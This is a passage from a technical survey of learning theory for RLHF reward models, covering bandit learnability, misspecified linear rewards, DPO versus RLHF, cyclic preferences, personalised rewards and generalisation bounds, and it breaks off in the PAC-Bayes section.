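The penalty helps by making the optimal policy change smoothly with the reward, so small errors reduce the penalised objective very little. In the South African example with $\beta = 1$, overestimating the reward difference by 0.1 lowers the objective by about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.2 lowers it by about 0.004. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss, so the loss is roughly proportional to the squared error. Squared errors shrink like $1/t$ as comparisons accumulate, so the total loss over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$. If the loss were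 proportional to the error itself, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, the total would grow like $2\sqrt T$.

The penalty also keeps every candidate policy within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy, so samples from the reference policy cover the responses any candidate policy might choose, and the learner doesn't need to explore deliberately. In simulations with linear rewards and six possible responses, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods but improved at about the same rate.

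None of this makes the hidden prize easy to find, because regret is measured against the best penalised policy. The numbers here come from the previous section's example of a single overrated response among 1,000. At $\beta = 1$, the best penalised policy gives the prize so rarely that a learner that never moved from the reference policy would have a regret of just 0.0007 per round. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best penalised policy gives the prize almost every time, so finding the prize matters, but the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in the bound is very large.

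### Is there a VC dimension for choosing?

The eluder dimension gives an upper bound that can be far too high. In classification, a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for learnability. Several papers examine whether some other number also determines learnability in bandit problems, where the learner queries responses, observes numerical rewards, and must end with a response within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A class of reward functions is learnable in this setting if, for each $\varepsilon$, some fixed number of queries is enough for every reward function in the class.

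For exact rewards that are always 0 or 1, Hanneke and Yang give a complete answer. A deterministic learner needs one query fewer than the size of the smallest set of responses that is certain to contain a good one, if any exists. For the hidden prize, that set has $N$ members, so the learner needs $N-1$ queries. For a learner that may randomise, the answer depends on the maximin volume, which is the highest chance of drawing a good response that a distribution over responses can guarantee, whatever the reward. The class is learnable exactly when this chance is positive, and the number of queries is roughly its inverse. For the hidden prize the chance is $1/N$. Randomising can also make an otherwise unlearnable class learnable. If every response between 0 and 1 is good except for finitely many unknown ones, a uniformly random choice is good with probability 1, while any fixed finite list might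 contain only bad ones.

No such answer exists for all classes of exact real-valued rewards. Hanneke and Yang define a class for which the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute that it is learnable. Their proof builds on an earlier undecidability result for EMX, a problem in which the learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution and must pick, from a family of sets, one with nearly the highest probability. They encode this problem in rewards. Querying some responses amounts to drawing samples, while the rewards of other responses reflect the probabilities of the sets. Whether learning is possible then depends on how large the infinite set of real numbers is, which the axioms do not determine.

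One can always define a dimension that gives the right number of queries, such as the length of the shortest successful query strategy. Hanneke and Yang describe a measure of this kind and call it almost tautological. A useful dimension should be easier to check than the original problem is to solve.

A proof that the VC dimension is at least $d$ needs only $d$ inputs and $2^d$ functions. In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove that no dimension whose lower bounds have finite proofs of this kind can characterise learning from exact rewards, even for finite classes. Suppose some finite part of a class proves that its dimension is large. We then add one response outside that part, whose reward encodes which response is best. The dimension is still large because the finite part has not changed, but two queries are now enough for learning.

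For the hidden prize, the construction adds an informative response whose reward is $i/2{,}000$ when the prize is at position $i$. For example, a reward of 0.2085 means the prize is response 417. Querying the informative response once therefore reveals the prize, but the eluder dimension is still at least 999.

This trick doesn't work in classification, because the learner must predict well on whatever inputs the distribution produces. If part of the input space is hard, the whole class is therefore hard. A learner that only has to choose a response needs just one good one, so adding a single response can make a hard problem trivial.

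In the same paper, Brukhim and colleagues show that a learner may need few queries but a lot of computation. In their second class, the first query returns a reward that encodes a logical formula with $n$ variables. If the formula has a solution, the first solution in a fixed order is itself a response, whose reward can reveal the position of the prize. Two queries are enough for a learner with unlimited computing time. But the learner has to find out whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem, so no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in $n$ unless RP = NP. (RP contains the problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly with errors on one side only, and most computer scientists believe that it is smaller than NP.) Brukhim and colleagues also give fast algorithms for this class that find a reward that fits the data and the best response under a known reward,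 so the hard step is deciding what to ask.

Noise changes the picture, because it hides small differences in reward. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, require the learner to succeed whatever the distribution of the noise, provided its average is zero. Under that requirement they characterise every learnable class. The measure, in the form that Brukhim and colleagues give, extends the maximin volume to real-valued rewards:

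$$\gamma_\varepsilon = \sup_{p}\;\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\;P_{x\sim p}\Big(\max_{x'}r(x')-r(x)\le\varepsilon\Big).$$

This is the highest guaranteed chance that a response drawn at random, from a distribution chosen in advance, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A class is learnable when this chance is positive for every $\varepsilon$. The number of queries needed is between about $\log(1/\gamma_\varepsilon)$ and $1/(\gamma_{\varepsilon/2}\,\varepsilon^2)$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For a prize among 1,000 responses and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the range is about 7 to 100,000, so the measure gives only a loose estimate of how long learning takes, even though it determines whether learning is possible.

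These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of feedback and rule out different things. The undecidable class depends on exact real-valued rewards, which can carry unlimited information in a single answer. Noise of arbitrary form destroys that information, which makes a general theorem possible. The result of Brukhim and colleagues rules out only dimensions whose lower bounds have finite proofs, and $\gamma_\varepsilon$ does not provide such proofs. Showing that $\gamma_\varepsilon$ is small requires checking every available response, since a single response that is best under all rewards would raise it to 1. The measures for 0/1 rewards also range over all responses, and a reward of 0 or 1 cannot encode which of a thousand positions holds a prize.

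Less is settled about the cases between exact rewards and arbitrary noise. Brukhim and colleagues study Gaussian noise and construct a class with $K$ ordinary responses and one informative response. With little noise, the learner needs only one query. With a standard deviation of 1, it needs on the order of $K^{2/3}$ queries, up to a logarithmic factor, or roughly 100 for $K = 1{,}000$. The best strategy is to query the informative response until about $K^{2/3}$ candidates remain, and then test those. For another class, which has infinitely many responses, one query is enough without noise, but no fixed number is enough once there is any Gaussian noise.

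They also find that searching efficiently can conflict with giving good responses during the search. An informative response may itself have a low reward, and in some classes every algorithm that finds the best response with close to the fewest queries incurs regret proportional to the number of queries.

### From ratings to comparisons

The work on bandit learnability assumes numerical rewards, whereas RLHF usually has only comparisons. Lower bounds carry over because a learner that can query exact rewards can simulate any comparison by querying both responses and adding Bradley-Terry noise. A task that takes $Q$ reward queries therefore takes at least $Q/2$ comparisons. For a 90% chance of finding a prize among 1,000 responses, the learner needs at least 450 comparisons, and noise makes the actual number higher.

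Positive results carry over under some conditions. Wang and colleagues assume that the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities is known and that its slope stays above some positive value. If the function is unknown, the best policy can remain undetermined even with only two candidates. The relevant eluder dimension is also that of a larger class, formed by adding every possible constant to each reward function. This hardly matters for linear rewards, but for a general class of eluder dimension $d$, their bound on the larger class's eluder dimension is of the order of $d^{1.5}/\varepsilon$ for single responses, which is 10,000 when $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

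Without noise, even linear rewards no longer have a small eluder dimension. The answers are then given by yes/no functions that divide the feature space by a plane, and Li and colleagues note that classes of such functions have infinite eluder dimension. If the questions are badly chosen, with pairs ever closer to a tie, the learner can go on forever meeting answers it couldn't predict. Bounds based on eluder dimension therefore give no guarantee here. The halving method for linear weights still works because it chooses its questions well and stops once the remaining uncertainty is small.

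Informative responses lose most of their value when the feedback is noisy comparisons. In the example with the prize at position $i$, the informative response beats a response of reward 0 with probability $\sigma(i/2{,}000)$. Using that probability alone to distinguish neighbouring positions takes more than 170 million comparisons. Comparing each of the 1,000 responses with a fixed one 400 times would almost certainly find the prize, and takes only 400,000 comparisons. The computational barrier remains under noise. Brukhim and colleagues state that with constant Gaussian noise a similar class needs on the order of $n^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, and still has no polynomial-time algorithm unless RP = NP.

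Neither the undecidability theorem nor the characterisation for noisy rewards directly covers Bradley-Terry comparisons. The theorem assumes that the learner sees exact rewards, which a comparison never reveals. The characterisation requires the learner to succeed under every form of noise, whereas the noise in Bradley-Terry comparisons has one known form. By repeating a comparison enough times, a learner could still estimate the reward difference to any desired precision, and so recover some of the information that makes exact rewards difficult for a general theory.

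## When the true reward is not linear

The error bars for linear rewards hold only if some weight vector $\theta^\star$ gives the true reward. The VC bound for noisy data does not need this assumption, so with enough comparisons the learner still predicts new pairs from the same source about as well as the best linear reward does. However, using a linear reward to make choices can lead to bad ones even when it predicts comparisons well.

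### A reward that rises and then falls

Suppose responses differ only in their level of detail $x$, which is 0, 1 or 2, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so too much detail is as bad as too little. The learner assumes $r = \theta x$. People compare responses with $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ in 90% of the comparisons, and $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ in the other 10%, and always prefer the one with the higher true reward. With a positive $\theta$, the learner predicts that people prefer the more detailed response, which is right 90% of the time, and no linear reward does better. But the greedy policy then chooses $x = 2$, which has the lowest possible true reward, 0.

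More comparisons from the same source do not help. With Bradley-Terry noise, people choose the more detailed response 68.5% of the time, so the fitted weight converges to $\log(0.685/0.315)$, or about 0.78. The error bar for the difference between $x=2$ and $x=0$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but it centres on 1.55, although the true difference is zero. Pessimism also fails, because once the error bars are short, the lower end of the bar for $x=2$ is above the estimate for $x=1$.

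Changing the mix of comparisons doesn't help either. If more than half of them are between 1 and 2, the fitted weight is negative and the policy gives $x=0$. A linear function of one number always has its maximum at an end of its range, so the policy can't give $x=1$ except in a tie.

Adding $x^2$ as a second feature solves the problem, since the true reward is $2x - x^2$. The two kinds of comparison have feature differences $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$, which are linearly independent, so the learner can estimate both weights. The extra feature helps even if people only compare 0 with 1. The data then contain no information about one direction in weight space, so the error bar for $x=2$ stays wide and a pessimistic learner chooses $x=1$, the best response. With only the feature $x$, the same data would produce a narrow error bar for $x=2$, and the learner would wrongly choose $x=2$.

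### Qualities that clash

Rewards can also be nonlinear because features interact. Suppose an apology or a joke alone adds 1 to the reward of a reply to a customer's complaint, but a reply with both has a reward of $-1$ because the joke makes the apology look insincere. If people only compare replies with one of these features to a plain reply, a linear reward fits every choice probability exactly. The policy then gives the reply with both, which people never compared with anything.

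Here, comparisons that include the missing combination show that a linear reward does not fit, but they do not fix the problem. Suppose people compare each of the five pairs of replies with unequal rewards equally often and never err. A positive weight on apologies correctly predicts that an apology beats a plain reply, but wrongly predicts that an apology and a joke together beat a joke alone. A negative weight does the reverse. The same holds for jokes, so a linear reward can order at most one of the two pairs correctly for apologies and one of the two for jokes. Even if it also orders the fifth pair correctly, it gets only three of the five right.

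Logistic regression gives both qualities a weight of about $-0.53$, although each is good on its own. The resulting reward orders three pairs correctly, and its policy gives the plain reply, which loses 1. A reward with a small positive weight on apologies and a large negative weight on jokes also orders three pairs correctly, but its policy gives the apology alone, one of the two best replies. A learner therefore cannot use accuracy on comparisons to choose between these two rewards.

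Adding a third feature, equal to 1 when both qualities are present, makes the reward linear again, with weights 1, 1 and $-3$. Adding one such feature for every pair means estimating 45 extra weights when there are ten original features, which is manageable, but about 8.4 million when there are 4,096.

### Nearly linear rewards

In these examples the true reward is far from linear. When the true reward is within a small $\varepsilon$ of a linear reward for every response, the prediction error increases very little. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, the mean squared error on responses from the training source is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$. Choosing a good response can be much harder, even for a learner that can query any response and see its exact reward.

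The difficulty arises because a high-dimensional space can contain many vectors that are almost perpendicular to one another. If $d$ is at least $8\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$, there are $k$ vectors of length 1 such that the inner product of any two lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If these vectors are the features of $k$ responses and $\theta$ equals the features of response $i$, the linear reward is 1 for response $i$ and within $\varepsilon$ of 0 for all the others. So the reward for a hidden prize, which is exactly linear only with one feature per response, is nearly linear with far fewer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, about 2,760 features are enough for a million responses, and a learner that must be certain of finding the prize needs about 500,000 queries on average.

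Lattimore and colleagues work out how the number of queries depends on the loss $\delta$ that the learner accepts. For some sets of features, it is at least

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)^{2}\right).$$

But if $\delta$ is larger than $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$, about $4d\log\log d+16$ queries are enough, whatever the features are. With 4,096 features, getting within $5\varepsilon$ of the best response can take more than 390 million queries. Getting within $183\varepsilon$ takes at most about 35,000.

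The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from the same quantity that sets the error bars, $\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}$, with $G$ in the role of $\Sigma$. The learner picks its queries so that this quantity is at most $\sqrt{2d}$ for every available response $b$. A misfit of up to $\varepsilon$ on each queried response can then shift the estimate for another response by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$. That response's own misfit adds up to another $\varepsilon$. As with any uniform error in the learned reward, the true reward of the response with the highest estimate can fall below the best available by up to twice this total.

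For ten features the result is reassuring. About 49 queries bring the learner within $11\varepsilon$ of the best response, which is 0.11 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the exponential lower bound never exceeds 2. With 4,096 features and rewards between 0 and 1, however, the guarantee is empty unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0055. (These figures are for exact rewards. A learner with only comparisons could repeatedly compare each chosen response with a fixed one. The misfit in a reward difference can be $2\varepsilon$, so the guaranteed loss would at most double, apart from noise.)

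Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) first proved the negative result in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, for agents that make $H$ choices in a row. Even if linear functions approximate the value of every action under every policy to within $\delta$, finding a policy within 1/2 of the best can take on the order of $\min\{2^H, \exp(d\delta^2/16)\}$ attempts. This holds even if the agent knows what each action leads to and only the reward is unknown.

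Du and colleagues say their examples are not pathological, since features drawn at random almost always have the required property. That is true of the features, but their construction still hides a single reward among $2^{H-1}$ end points. The results show that a small approximation error is not a sufficient assumption, but they don't show that human preferences, which usually give similar responses similar rewards, are this hard to learn.

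### RLHF and direct preference optimisation

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) compare RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. They assume that the reward is linear in $d_R$ features and the policy is log-linear in $d_P$ features $\psi$, meaning that $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$.

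If the true reward lies in the class and the policy's features can express it, their bounds on suboptimality are of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO},$$

leaving out coverage factors. Both methods also incur a cost from the KL penalty, of order $\beta$ times the divergence between the best policy and the reference policy. RLHF can make $\beta$ very small, but DPO's bound then becomes large. Nika and colleagues' choice of $\beta$ for DPO, $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, gives a bound of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. With 10 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, the bounds are about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants.

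Nika and colleagues also suggest that when both dimensions are equal, DPO does better in large samples, because $1/n$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This is doubtful, because if the reward and the policy use the same features and the reference policy is log-linear, both methods maximise the same likelihood and return the same policy, as long as the limits on the weights do not affect the result. Any difference between their rates at a given $\beta$ must then come from the analysis.

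When the true reward is outside the class, they assume that some linear reward is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ of it everywhere. RLHF's bound then has an extra term $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, which does not shrink with more data. DPO's extra term is the smaller of $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ and a quantity of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^\star}\|\pi^\star)$, where $\pi^\star$ is the best penalised policy and $\pi_{\theta^\star}$ is its best log-linear fit. They conclude that lowering $\beta$ as the data grow can remove the effect of misspecification in DPO.

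The conclusion depends on what the policy's features can express. Nika and colleagues assume that $\pi^\star$ is itself log-linear. The formula for the best penalised policy gives

$$r^\star(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a function of } x,$$

so if both policies are log-linear, the true reward is linear in $\psi$, apart from a constant for each prompt. It lies outside the class only because the reward model has a shorter list of features, and RLHF with the features $\psi$ would have no misfit either. If $\pi^\star$ isn't log-linear, the KL divergence can grow as $\beta$ falls. In the level-of-detail example with a uniform reference policy, it grows like $2/(3\beta)$, so the product tends to 2/3 instead of zero.

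The term $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ for RLHF is also too small in general. Suppose the true rewards are as follows:

| Response | Accuracy, brevity | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate | $(1,0)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slightly brief | $(0,0.1)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Very brief | $(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 |

A linear reward with weights 0.6 and 0.09 is within about 0.09 of the truth for every response, so the bound allows a loss of at most 0.18 as the data grow without limit and the penalty vanishes. But if people only compare the plain response with the accurate one and with the slightly brief one, maximum likelihood gives weights 0.6 and 1. The policy then chooses the very brief response and loses 0.6. Varying brevity by only 0.1 in the comparisons magnifies the misfit, as in the results on nearly linear rewards. The bound leaves out this magnification, so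 it cannot hold for every dataset.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the true reward is outside the set of rewards DPO can represent, DPO can produce a policy that reverses people's preferences or earns less reward than the reference policy. Each policy $\pi$ corresponds to an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and DPO picks the implicit reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair of responses by how often people compared it.

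Both happen in the level-of-detail example. A uniform reference policy earns an average reward of 0.33. With a log-linear policy in $x$ and $\beta = 1$, DPO makes $x=2$ more likely than $x=1$ and earns 0.28. With $\beta = 0.1$, it earns less than 0.001. The paper says that RLHF, unlike DPO, can never decrease average reward, but this requires a correct reward model. With a correct reward model and the same restricted policies, RLHF would stay at the uniform policy, since no other policy of this form gives $x=1$ more often. With the linear reward model and $\beta = 1$, RLHF returns the same policy as DPO and also earns 0.28.

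So neither method is better for every kind of misfit. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise finds that which method does better depends on what is misspecified, and supports its theory with experiments on small language models. In the examples here, separating the two steps helps when the reward model can express something the policy cannot, and DPO helps when the policy has the richer features.

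### Preferences that no reward represents

Adding features cannot help if no reward function of any form fits people's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference between their rewards, and these differences cancel around any cycle of responses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* states that a reward function fits the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle.

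This condition is stricter than transitivity. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the log-odds are 0.41 each, so Bradley-Terry requires log-odds of 0.81 for A over C, or 69%. If the actual share is 60%, the preferences are transitive but no reward fits them.

Limited attention can produce such data, because it scales the log-odds of different pairs by different amounts. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But if people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total number of wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 and B about 128, so the fit puts B first.

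In this case a learner that only minimises wrong predictions does better. The order A, B, C predicts 69% of choices correctly, while the order that puts B first predicts 63%. The VC guarantee covers this learner no matter how uneven people's attention is.

Attention also changes how much the learner can infer from a comparison. Suppose one response is better by 1 and the learner must identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. The paper's lower bound on the number of answers needed is 4 at full attention and about 324 at a tenth of that. A nearly even split can therefore mean either that two responses are equally good or that most people missed an important difference between them.

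Response times could help to separate these cases. The paper analyses 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while its response time carried 0.035 bits. The task was about perception, and the paper does not test whether response times are also informative for judgements of text.

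The paper looks for cycles in real feedback using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an expected 2.5% from sampling noise alone ($p = 0.008$). The evidence weakened to $p = 0.06$ when ties counted as half a win for each side. Using the best single score for each model loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that loss is noise. Because the votes combine many people and prompts, we cannot tell from them whether attention caused the cycles.

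Disagreement between people can also cause cycles. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each group has a consistent reward, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. An alternative to fitting a reward is to look for a von Neumann winner, a policy whose response has at least a 50% chance of being preferred to that of any other policy. Here it gives each response a third of the time. In the attention example it always gives A, which the Bradley-Terry fit ranked second.

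### Personal weights on shared features

Even without cycles, a single reward can serve a divided population badly. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer dissatisfies 49% of people, while giving each answer in proportion to its support dissatisfies everyone about half the time. More comparisons don't help unless the system has information about whose preferences it should satisfy.

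Their model keeps rewards linear but gives each person $h$ a weight vector $w_h$:

$$r_h(x,y) = w_h\cdot\varphi(x,y).$$

Everyone shares the features $\varphi$, which a neural network learns from all the comparisons. For a new person, the features stay fixed, and fitting $w_h$ is an ordinary logistic regression.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much this saves. Suppose a language model provides 4,096 features and a shared linear map reduces them to 10. For 1,000 people, separate weights on the original features require about 4.1 million parameters, while the shared map and personal weights together require about 51,000. Each person must still supply enough comparisons to estimate their own 10 weights. The paper's result also requires people's weights to vary in all 10 directions, because otherwise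 the data cannot reveal all the shared features.

Park and colleagues suggest sorting people into groups, with one reward per group, when each person provides too little data. Using more groups captures the differences between people better but leaves fewer comparisons for estimating each reward.

Barreto and colleagues find that collecting data from more people helps more than collecting extra data from the same people. Their bound on the gap between training and test error does not go to zero if the number of people stays fixed, however many comparisons each person makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest with one comparison per person, even though a single comparison provides very little information about that person's weights.

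In the main experiments, simulated people each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model learned its own features from about 61,000 comparisons. With 32 learned features and 10 comparisons from a new person, it predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. When the features were learned without distinguishing between people, giving each person their own weights did no better than using a single shared reward, so the training data must record who made each choice.

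These simulated people were built with linear rewards, so the experiments test whether the method can find shared features, not whether human preferences are linear. In a less artificial test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated people with existing reward models trained on human judgements, and kept only examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. The method matched or beat the shared reward in most cases.

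Personal weights address only the misfit caused by combining different people. Park and colleagues still assume that each person's reward lies in the class. If each person prefers a moderate level of detail, a personal weight on $x$ fails just as a shared one does, and the features must include something like $x^2$.

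## Reward models built on large neural networks

The last layer of a typical reward model is linear in the features it receives. But developers usually train the rest of the network on the comparisons too, so the features change during training, whereas Zhu and colleagues assume they are fixed. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, argue that the linear-reward assumption does not hold in practical RLHF. A finite VC dimension is a more realistic assumption for these networks, but the dimension is so large that the resulting bound is uninformative.

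### What fixing the features leaves out

The reward can be written as $r(x,y) = u\cdot h_w(x,y)$, where $w$ are the weights of the network that computes the features and $u$ are the weights of the last layer. This reward is linear if $w$ is fixed, but if $w$ can vary, the reward class contains a different linear class for every setting of $w$, and the number of features no longer limits its size. Even with one trainable feature, the class contains every reward function if the network can give that feature any value on any response.

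The error bars can also be wrong when a network learns its features from the comparisons. Suppose judges choose by tossing a coin, so the true reward is zero everywhere, and each response appears in only one of 100,000 comparisons. A flexible enough network can memorise the outcomes and produce a feature that is 1 for every winner and 0 for every loser. Fitting a weight of size at most 1 to this single feature gives a weight of 1. With $d = 1$ and $C = 1$, the formula for linear rewards gives an error of at most about 0.03, but the actual error is 1. The formula fails here because its proof assumes that the features were chosen without using the outcomes.

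Training the features has an advantage as well, which shows up in a single step of gradient descent. Suppose people preferred a response with features $h^+$ to one with features $h^-$. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ on this comparison changes the reward $\bar r$ of some other response, with features $\bar h$, by

$$\eta\, g\,\Big[\,\bar h\cdot(h^+-h^-)\;+\;\nabla_w \bar r\cdot(\nabla_w r^+-\nabla_w r^-)\Big],$$

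where $g$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice. If the features are fixed, only the first product remains. A preference for an accurate response over an inaccurate one then raises the reward of every other response in proportion to its accuracy. The second product comes from changes in the features themselves. It allows the network to learn a feature that was missing, such as the clash between an apology and a joke, but it also allows the network to memorise noise.

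Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, base their theory on the first product alone because the second depends on the details of the network and is hard to interpret. In their main experiments, they trained all the weights and found the pattern the theory predicted. This supports assuming fixed features when predicting which reward models generalise better, but it does not validate the numerical bounds.

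Some developers do freeze the features. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes this as common when data or computing power is scarce. It trains a reward model on the 2,048 frozen features of Llama-3.2-1B, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In theory, if only 50 of the 2,048 weights matter, the number of comparisons needed grows with about $50\log(2048/50)$, or 186, instead of 2,048. When the researchers trained the whole network, applying the penalty to the last layer improved accuracy by 0.9% in both models they examined, which is only weak evidence that so few features matter.

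*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from a linear layer trained on the frozen features of a model that processes images and text. What the linear layer learned depended on which of the model's layers supplied the features and which comparisons it was trained on, so freezing the features doesn't remove the need to choose them well. The resulting reward model is linear in those features, but people's true reward may not be.

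### The bounds in numbers

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that VC dimension grows with the number of weights, which often makes bounds based on it trivial for modern language models. A rough calculation can treat the VC dimension of a reward model with 7 billion weights as 7 billion. With 100,000 noisy comparisons, the VC formula limits the excess error to $\sqrt{7\times10^9/10^5}$, or about 265, which is trivial because no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would take 700 billion comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's rankings contained at most about 1.2 million.

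A bound is vacuous if every possible result satisfies it. A vacuous bound does not show that a reward model fails to generalise, since every reward model, good or bad, has an error below 265. The lower bounds of VC theory don't show this either, because they concern only the worst possible distribution of comparisons. In practice, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new labelers fairly well.

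Developers can also measure accuracy without any theory of the reward class. With 10,000 independent comparisons held out of training, the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. Like the VC bound, this guarantee covers only comparisons from the same source. The theory is still needed to explain why a reward model generalises and to predict how many comparisons the next one will need.

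Fixed features give a much smaller bound. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the VC formula limits the excess error to $\sqrt{d/n}$, or about 0.20. If the best linear reward predicts 73% of choices, the learned reward is guaranteed to predict at least about 53%, slightly better than guessing.

The bound on reward differences divides 0.20 by $\gamma$, the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range. With $C = 1$ again, this gives about 1 for $LB = 1$ and about 30 for $LB = 5$. A model that predicts a tie for every pair has a typical error of at most 1 when $LB = 1$ and at most 5 when $LB = 5$, so this bound guarantees nothing useful in either case. The large-sample formula divides by $\sqrt\gamma$ instead and gives about 0.5 and 2.5, which are better but still large errors.

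Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold, roughly a curved surface within the full feature space. This doesn't guarantee a small bound, because the linear bound depends on how many directions the features vary in, and a low-dimensional manifold can curve through many. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but curves through two directions. If the features varied in only 100 directions, the bound at $LB = 1$ would fall from 1 to 0.16, but at $LB = 5$ it would still be 4.8.

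### Norms and margins

A network with billions of weights may use only a small part of what it could represent. Several kinds of generalisation bound therefore depend on the solution that training finds, or on the training procedure, rather than on the number of weights.

Norm bounds measure the size of the weights, and margin bounds also take into account how clearly the model separates the responses in each pair. For fixed features, a standard result limits the error on new comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to

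$$\text{(share of training pairs with margin below } \rho) \;+\; \frac{2LB}{\rho\sqrt n} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, $\rho$ is a threshold chosen in advance, and $L$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature differences. The number of features does not appear. With $LB = 5$, $\rho = 1$ and 100,000 comparisons, the last two terms total less than 0.04.

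The first term makes the bound weak because people's choices are noisy. Suppose the reward model orders 27% of the training pairs wrongly and another 33% correctly but by a margin of less than 1. The first term is then 60% and the whole bound is 64%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of guessing. With $\rho = 0.25$, the first term might fall to 36%, but the second rises to 13%, for a total of about 49%.

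Gradient descent can keep the weights small without an explicit limit. Razin and colleagues use an earlier result for fixed features and training data that some linear reward fits perfectly. In this case, gradient descent converges to the direction of the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every preferred response a reward at least 1 higher than the rejected one. The reward model eventually orders correctly any new pair that this solution does. But when judges disagree, a linear reward on 4,096 fixed features will rarely fit 100,000 comparisons perfectly.

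Norm bounds for deep networks typically multiply the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If each of 32 layers can double a vector's length, the product is about 4 billion. Zhu, Alur and Kang note that large spectral norms often make these bounds vacuous too.

### Stability

The stability argument that Li, Yi and colleagues apply to policies also works for reward models if we replace one training comparison instead of one prompt. Suppose we fit a linear reward by logistic regression with the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, and feature differences have length at most $L$. Replacing one comparison changes the gradient of the average loss by at most $2L/n$ at any fixed weights. Because of the penalty, moving the weights changes the gradient of the full objective by at least $\lambda$ times the distance moved.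 The fitted weights therefore move by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$, and the loss on any pair changes by at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$.

This number also bounds the average gap between training and test loss, because a comparison that barely affects the fit gets nearly the same loss whether or not it was in the training data. With $L = 1$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.02, while guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The bound again does not depend on $d$. A larger penalty makes the fit more stable but can make it less accurate.

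The argument requires a loss function with a single minimum. A deep network's loss has many, so changing one comparison could in principle lead training to a quite different solution.

### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds measure how far the learned model is from a prior chosen before the data arrived. In the simplest version, each possible model $h$ has a prior probability $P(h)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all models satisfy

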